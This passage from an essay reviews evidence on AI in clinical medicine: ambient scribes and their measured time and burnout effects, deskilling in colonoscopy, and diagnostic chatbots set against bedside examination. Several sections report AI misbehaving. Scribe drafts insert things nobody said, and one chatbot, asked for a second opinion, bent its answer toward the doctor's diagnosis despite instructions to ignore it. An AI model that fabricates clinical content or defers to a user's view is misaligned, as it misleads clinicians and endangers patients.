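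Paulsen's main addition is an argument from the cardiologist Jason Ryan. In *The physical exam in the AI era*, Ryan (2026) predicts that AI will soon take part in nearly every decision about patients, and that its advice will be only as good as the findings doctors give it. A physician who reports clear lungs when there are faint crackles will get bad recommendations. In 2018 Verghese and his coauthors wanted careful examinations partly because they would improve the data in the record, whereas Ryan is concerned with the patient the doctor is treating now.

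According to Verghese and McGee's chapter, about 22 percent of patients with cough and fever have pneumonia. Crackles raise the probability to about 44 percent, and their absence lowers it to about 18 percent. If crackles were wrongly reported as absent, a model that accepted the report would start from less than half the correct probability, although a chest X-ray could correct the error. The drop-down boxes could do more harm than an untrained ear, because a template can supply a normal finding for an examination that never took place, and the software would have no obvious way to detect this.

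Francisco Torres, a specialist in physical medicine whom Paulsen also quotes, is more confident about the value of examining patients by hand. He says that no imaging technology can match what a skilled clinician gathers at the bedside within minutes. That claim is about current machines and could become false. His advice on when to order tests is easier to defend. In KevinMD's *The enduring value of the physical exam in modern medicine* (2026), he recommends using scans and laboratory tests for the questions that remain after a thorough history and examination.

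Paulsen ends with a warning from four of Verghese's Stanford colleagues, Poonam Hosamani, Jeffrey Chi, Kevin Keet and Jason Hom. They write that it would be a triumph if AI gave trainees back the time they spend at the computer. But the iPatient could also become "an even more abstract 'AI-Patient,'" with trainees spending still more time on a screen. Their editorial, *From iPatient to Ai-Patient* (2026), describes what happened when their hospital adopted an electronic record in 2008. Trainees no longer had to hunt for charts at five in the morning, and the time they needed to prepare for rounds seemed to halve immediately. But they later spent hours a day with the chart, and many came to prefer discussing patients away from the bedside.

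## What studies of AI scribes and diagnostic chatbots show

According to the Stanford editorial, new software in 2008 saved trainees time at first but later took up more of it. Researchers have begun to measure whether generative AI will do the same. Verghese took no part in their studies and may never have commented on them, but the results bear on his hope that better tools can relieve doctors of clerical work, his worry about bedside skill, and the 2018 formula that the machine predicts and the human decides.

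### From recording to signed note

A doctor using an ambient AI scribe asks the patient's permission and records the visit, typically on a phone. The software sorts the conversation into the usual sections of a clinical note. It leaves out small talk but keeps, for example, a relative's recent cancer diagnosis, according to KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist*. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) describes a scribe made by Abridge. Its draft appears almost at once, and the doctor can highlight a passage to read the transcript or hear the recording behind it. The doctor then corrects the draft, moves it into the electronic record and signs it.

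The doctor's check matters because a scribe's draft can include things nobody said, such as a plan to send the patient to a neurologist. Kaiser Permanente, which offers scribes to more than 25,000 clinicians, told KFF Health News that such inventions are "quite rare." Robert Wachter, who criticized Verghese in 2009, likes scribes but says in Medical Economics' *The AI tool physicians actually love* (2026) that a doctor who has just read 49 perfect notes won't read the fiftieth as carefully. He mentions early talk of planting errors to keep reviewers alert.

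### How much time scribes save

*Ambient artificial intelligence scribes* (Shah, Devon-Sand and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the earliest pilots, which followed 48 physicians for three months at Stanford, Verghese's own institution. Among the 38 who completed surveys both before and after the pilot, task load scores fell by 24 points on a 100-point scale, and burnout scores also fell.

Olson and colleagues surveyed clinicians at six US health systems before and after 30 days of using Abridge's AI scribe. Among the 186 clinicians in the burnout analysis, the share with burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent. Clinicians' ratings of their ability to give patients undivided attention rose from 6.5 to 8.6 out of 10.

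These are large changes, but a before-and-after survey can't show that the scribe caused them. Burnout also changes with the season and staffing, and neither study had a comparison group of doctors without a scribe. Olson and colleagues' participants were volunteers, and only 272 of the 451 who enrolled completed both surveys, so people who disliked the tool may have dropped out. The survey wasn't anonymous, and the vendor sent it out at five of the six systems. One of the paper's authors works for the vendor, although the two who analyzed the data took no money from it. Response rates were much lower in two pilots described in the Harvard Gazette's *Physicians embrace AI note-taking technology* (2025), where 22 percent of users at Mass General Brigham and 11 percent at Emory answered the last survey.

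A randomized trial assigns AI scribes to doctors at random, so a quiet month or a new manager should affect the groups with and without scribes equally. The doctors still know whether they have a scribe, which can bias their answers about burnout, but enthusiasm is less likely to distort the computer's log of their time spent on notes.

Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA ran such a trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), with 238 physicians in 14 specialties. For two months, a third had the scribe Nabla, a third had Microsoft's DAX Copilot and a third had neither. Nabla cut the time spent writing notes by 9.5 percent compared with the control group. DAX cut it by 1.7 percent, which could easily be due to chance. Burnout and task load seemed to improve with both. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which probably made the effect smaller. They reported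 that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally."

University of Wisconsin researchers randomly assigned 66 clinicians to start using an AI scribe in week 1, 7 or 13, and compared those using it with those still waiting. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a 20 percent reduction in burnout, 21 fewer minutes on notes and 30 fewer minutes of work outside working hours. According to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a research review, the reduction in time on notes was per day, and professional fulfillment did not improve significantly.

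The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026), compared how work changed over the same months for 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes at five academic centers and 6,772 colleagues who didn't. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation, a reduction of about 10 percent. Their work outside scheduled hours didn't change significantly. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes, but most adopters used it less than that. The study wasn't randomized, and most adopters chose to have a scribe, so they may have differed from their colleagues in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

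Doctors tend to overestimate how much time AI scribes save them. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most doctors reported saving hours a week outside clinic, while computer logs showed that they saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Simulations also overstate the savings. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, scribes cut documentation time by 69 percent in staged visits, several times the reduction measured in any working clinic.

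AI scribes save little time, yet doctors feel much better using them. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-center study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the minutes saved are "unlikely to fully account" for the fall in burnout that others have found. A likely explanation is that typing while listening is tiring, even when it takes little extra time.

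A study from Singapore supports this and comes closest to measuring what Verghese calls presence. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026), trained observers sat in on 169 consultations by nine clinicians, some with a scribe and some without. Clinicians made eye contact 77 percent of the time with the scribe and 70 percent without it. Documentation took 4.5 minutes with the scribe instead of 5.3, and visits were about the same length. So patients got more attention within the same visit, though nine clinicians at one hospital are a small sample.

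The evidence is still limited. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, found only two randomized trials among 13 studies of AI scribes. By its estimate, the next clinic to try an AI scribe might see no improvement in burnout.

### Where the saved time goes

If time-saving tools create new work, as Verghese has remarked, a better scribe could lengthen a doctor's day. Suppose the clinic in the invented example fills the saved hour with three more 20-minute visits, and each visit also brings five minutes of later work on test results and messages. Each doctor would provide 600 more visits over 200 working days but go home 15 minutes later than before the scribe arrived.

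None of the five centers in the study by Rotenstein and colleagues required adopters to see more patients in return for a scribe, though adopters had about one extra visit every two weeks. The 16 minutes saved isn't enough for even one 20-minute visit, so managers have had little temptation yet to fill the time with more patients. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, thinks they will do so unless doctors organize and bargain for longer visits. Verghese made a similar point to the AMA about pushing for better technology, but Topol also asks for control of the schedule.

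Wachter adds that scribes don't help with the inbox. Doctors now spend their evenings on patients' messages as well as notes, and he told Medical Economics that messages need a separate solution. This may be why Rotenstein and colleagues found a smaller saving in total time on the electronic record (13 minutes) than in documentation time. They suggest that doctors spent some of the saved time on messages, test results and old records, but they didn't track how doctors used it.

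### Whether AI erodes skill

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken a clinical skill comes from colonoscopy. The doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues in Poland compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the software before and after it came into routine use. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4 percent of the later ones (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers told GI & Hepatology News, in an article on The Hospitalist's website, that they hadn't expected so large a drop.

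The comparison has the same weakness as the burnout surveys. Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Sánchez calls the finding a "signal," his term for a result that comes from a single study or from a design that leaves other explanations open.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI in colonoscopies. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimeters in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before they had the software and 27.2 percent after it was removed. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with the software and 36.3 percent afterward.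 After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no difference between the less experienced doctors' rates before and after they used the software.

The trial is some evidence against deskilling but doesn't rule it out. Several of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, which is nearly as large as the drop in the Polish study.

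Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of the bedside examination. It would be hard to do because no registry lists the enlarged spleens that doctors failed to feel, whereas colonoscopy produces a count of what the doctor found, and a clinic can switch the software off. The danger is also different, since colonoscopy software does some of the looking but a chatbot can't feel a spleen. A chatbot could still lead doctors to stop feeling for enlarged spleens if they came to trust its answer without an examination, much as Verghese complains that they trust scans.

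Scribes may have the opposite effect, because they can't write down a finding that nobody mentions. Dina Capalongo, a primary care doctor in Pennsylvania, told KFF Health News that she now describes her examination aloud, such as when she listens over the neck artery and hears no murmur. Patients have told her they never knew why doctors listened there. This suits Verghese's idea of the examination as a ritual. It may also discourage doctors from recording a normal finding they never checked, since they would have to say it aloud to a patient who knows they didn't check. But Genevieve Melton-Meaux, a colorectal surgeon in Minnesota, considers it insensitive to recite findings to a frightened patient during an uncomfortable examination, so she records hers after the visit.

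AI may put doctors' reasoning at greater risk than their manual skills. Wachter thinks he loses a little when he doesn't type his own note, because doctors sometimes notice a forgotten question or a link between symptoms as they write. In an article by Dhruv Khullar that Longreads excerpts, the medical student Benjamin Popokh describes consulting AI after almost every patient. He realized that he hadn't thought about a single case on his own, and now makes himself settle on a diagnosis before he consults AI. This is only an anecdote, but medical schools could test his rule.

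### Who should decide

Under the 2018 formula, the machine makes the predictions when it is demonstrably more accurate, and in some tests of diagnosis it now is. In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors who worked through written cases with GPT-4 scored 76 percent, only slightly higher than the 74 percent scored by doctors without it, and the difference could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

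Adam Rodman of Harvard, who worked on that trial, then tried telling doctors when to consult the AI. According to Longreads, his team had some doctors read the AI's opinion first and others give it their own diagnosis and ask for a second opinion. Both groups did better than doctors working alone. But when the chatbot went second, its opinion was often biased toward the doctor's diagnosis, even though the researchers had told it to ignore that diagnosis.

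Written cases are easier to diagnose than patients because someone has already collected the relevant facts. Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. Topol reports that in a randomized trial of nearly 40,000 visits in Nairobi, an AI consultation tool reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. Clinicians still saw the patients and made the decisions, so the trial is stronger evidence for AI assisting clinicians than for AI replacing them.

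Other results are much worse. Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD* (2026) cites a test of 21 general-purpose models in which each failed more than 80 percent of the time to list the diagnoses that could explain a patient's symptoms. An audit of five popular chatbots found problems in about half of their answers to health questions. A systematic review found accuracy ranging from 25 to 97.8 percent. An average means little across such a wide range, and accuracy must depend heavily on the model, the cases and the scoring. Models also improve faster than journals publish, so an older model's failure is weak evidence about a current one.

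Doctors don't reliably catch the failures either. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI.

Lee Schwamm, a neurologist at Yale, argues that the doctor's advantage lies in gathering the facts. In *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (Kolata, 2026), he imagines a patient who woke up dizzy with a "dead" arm. "Dizzy" could mean faint or spinning, and "dead" could mean numb or weak. He says a chatbot can't get this information itself. That is only half right, since a chatbot can ask whether the room was spinning. But it can't prick the arm with a pin, which is how Schwamm would find out whether the patient can still feel it. His example supports the bedside examination more than it supports the doctor's superior reasoning.

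In October 2026, Rodman and Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia argued that humans should still make treatment decisions even if AI could diagnose perfectly. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarizes their commentary. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases and records, but argue that treatment has no single correct answer because someone has to choose which risks a particular patient should take. Trials often leave out people with several illnesses or unusual goals, so good doctors sometimes depart from guidelines, and "someone must answer for that deviation." They write that a clinician who will answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose."

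This argument goes further than the 2018 article, which said that humans should decide but gave less of a reason. It can be challenged, because having something to lose doesn't always improve judgment. A doctor who fears blame may order a scan the patient doesn't need. A hospital or a software company could also answer for a decision, at least in court. Parsons and Rodman would probably reply that neither has to face the patient at the next appointment. They also set a demanding condition, that accountability is real only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision." A doctor who signs whatever the software proposes doesn't meet that condition, and neither would one who had lost the skill to disagree.

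### Empathy and touch

Patients often find chatbots kinder than clinicians, though Verghese's defenders might expect the human side of medicine to be safe from AI. In a review of 15 studies comparing text messages from chatbots and clinicians, patients rated the chatbots more empathetic in all but two, according to Topol. Fatigue and time pressure don't affect a chatbot's replies. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford internist, told Kolata that he practices difficult conversations with a chatbot before he talks to a dying patient about a feeding tube, and that the chatbot is uncomfortably good at these conversations.

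Verghese could reply that those studies compared only written messages, so nobody in them could compare a kind message with a careful examination. He has never claimed that doctors write better messages. The trust he describes comes from a person who is in the room and examines the body. A chatbot that writes a sympathetic message about a patient's pain still can't press on the abdomen and ask whether it hurts there.

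The reply applies only to patients who get a careful examination. Someone whose doctor spends 15 minutes facing a screen may reasonably prefer the chatbot, and someone who can't get an appointment isn't examined at all. In a 2026 poll cited by Patient Care Online, 32 percent of US adults had used AI for health information in the past year. About one in five said one reason was that they couldn't get an appointment or had no regular provider, though more wanted a quick answer. Robert Shpiner, a physician at UCLA, thinks people turn to chatbots because they are available, whether or not their advice is wise. He says ten more minutes with a patient who fears a brain tumor can make a scan unnecessary.
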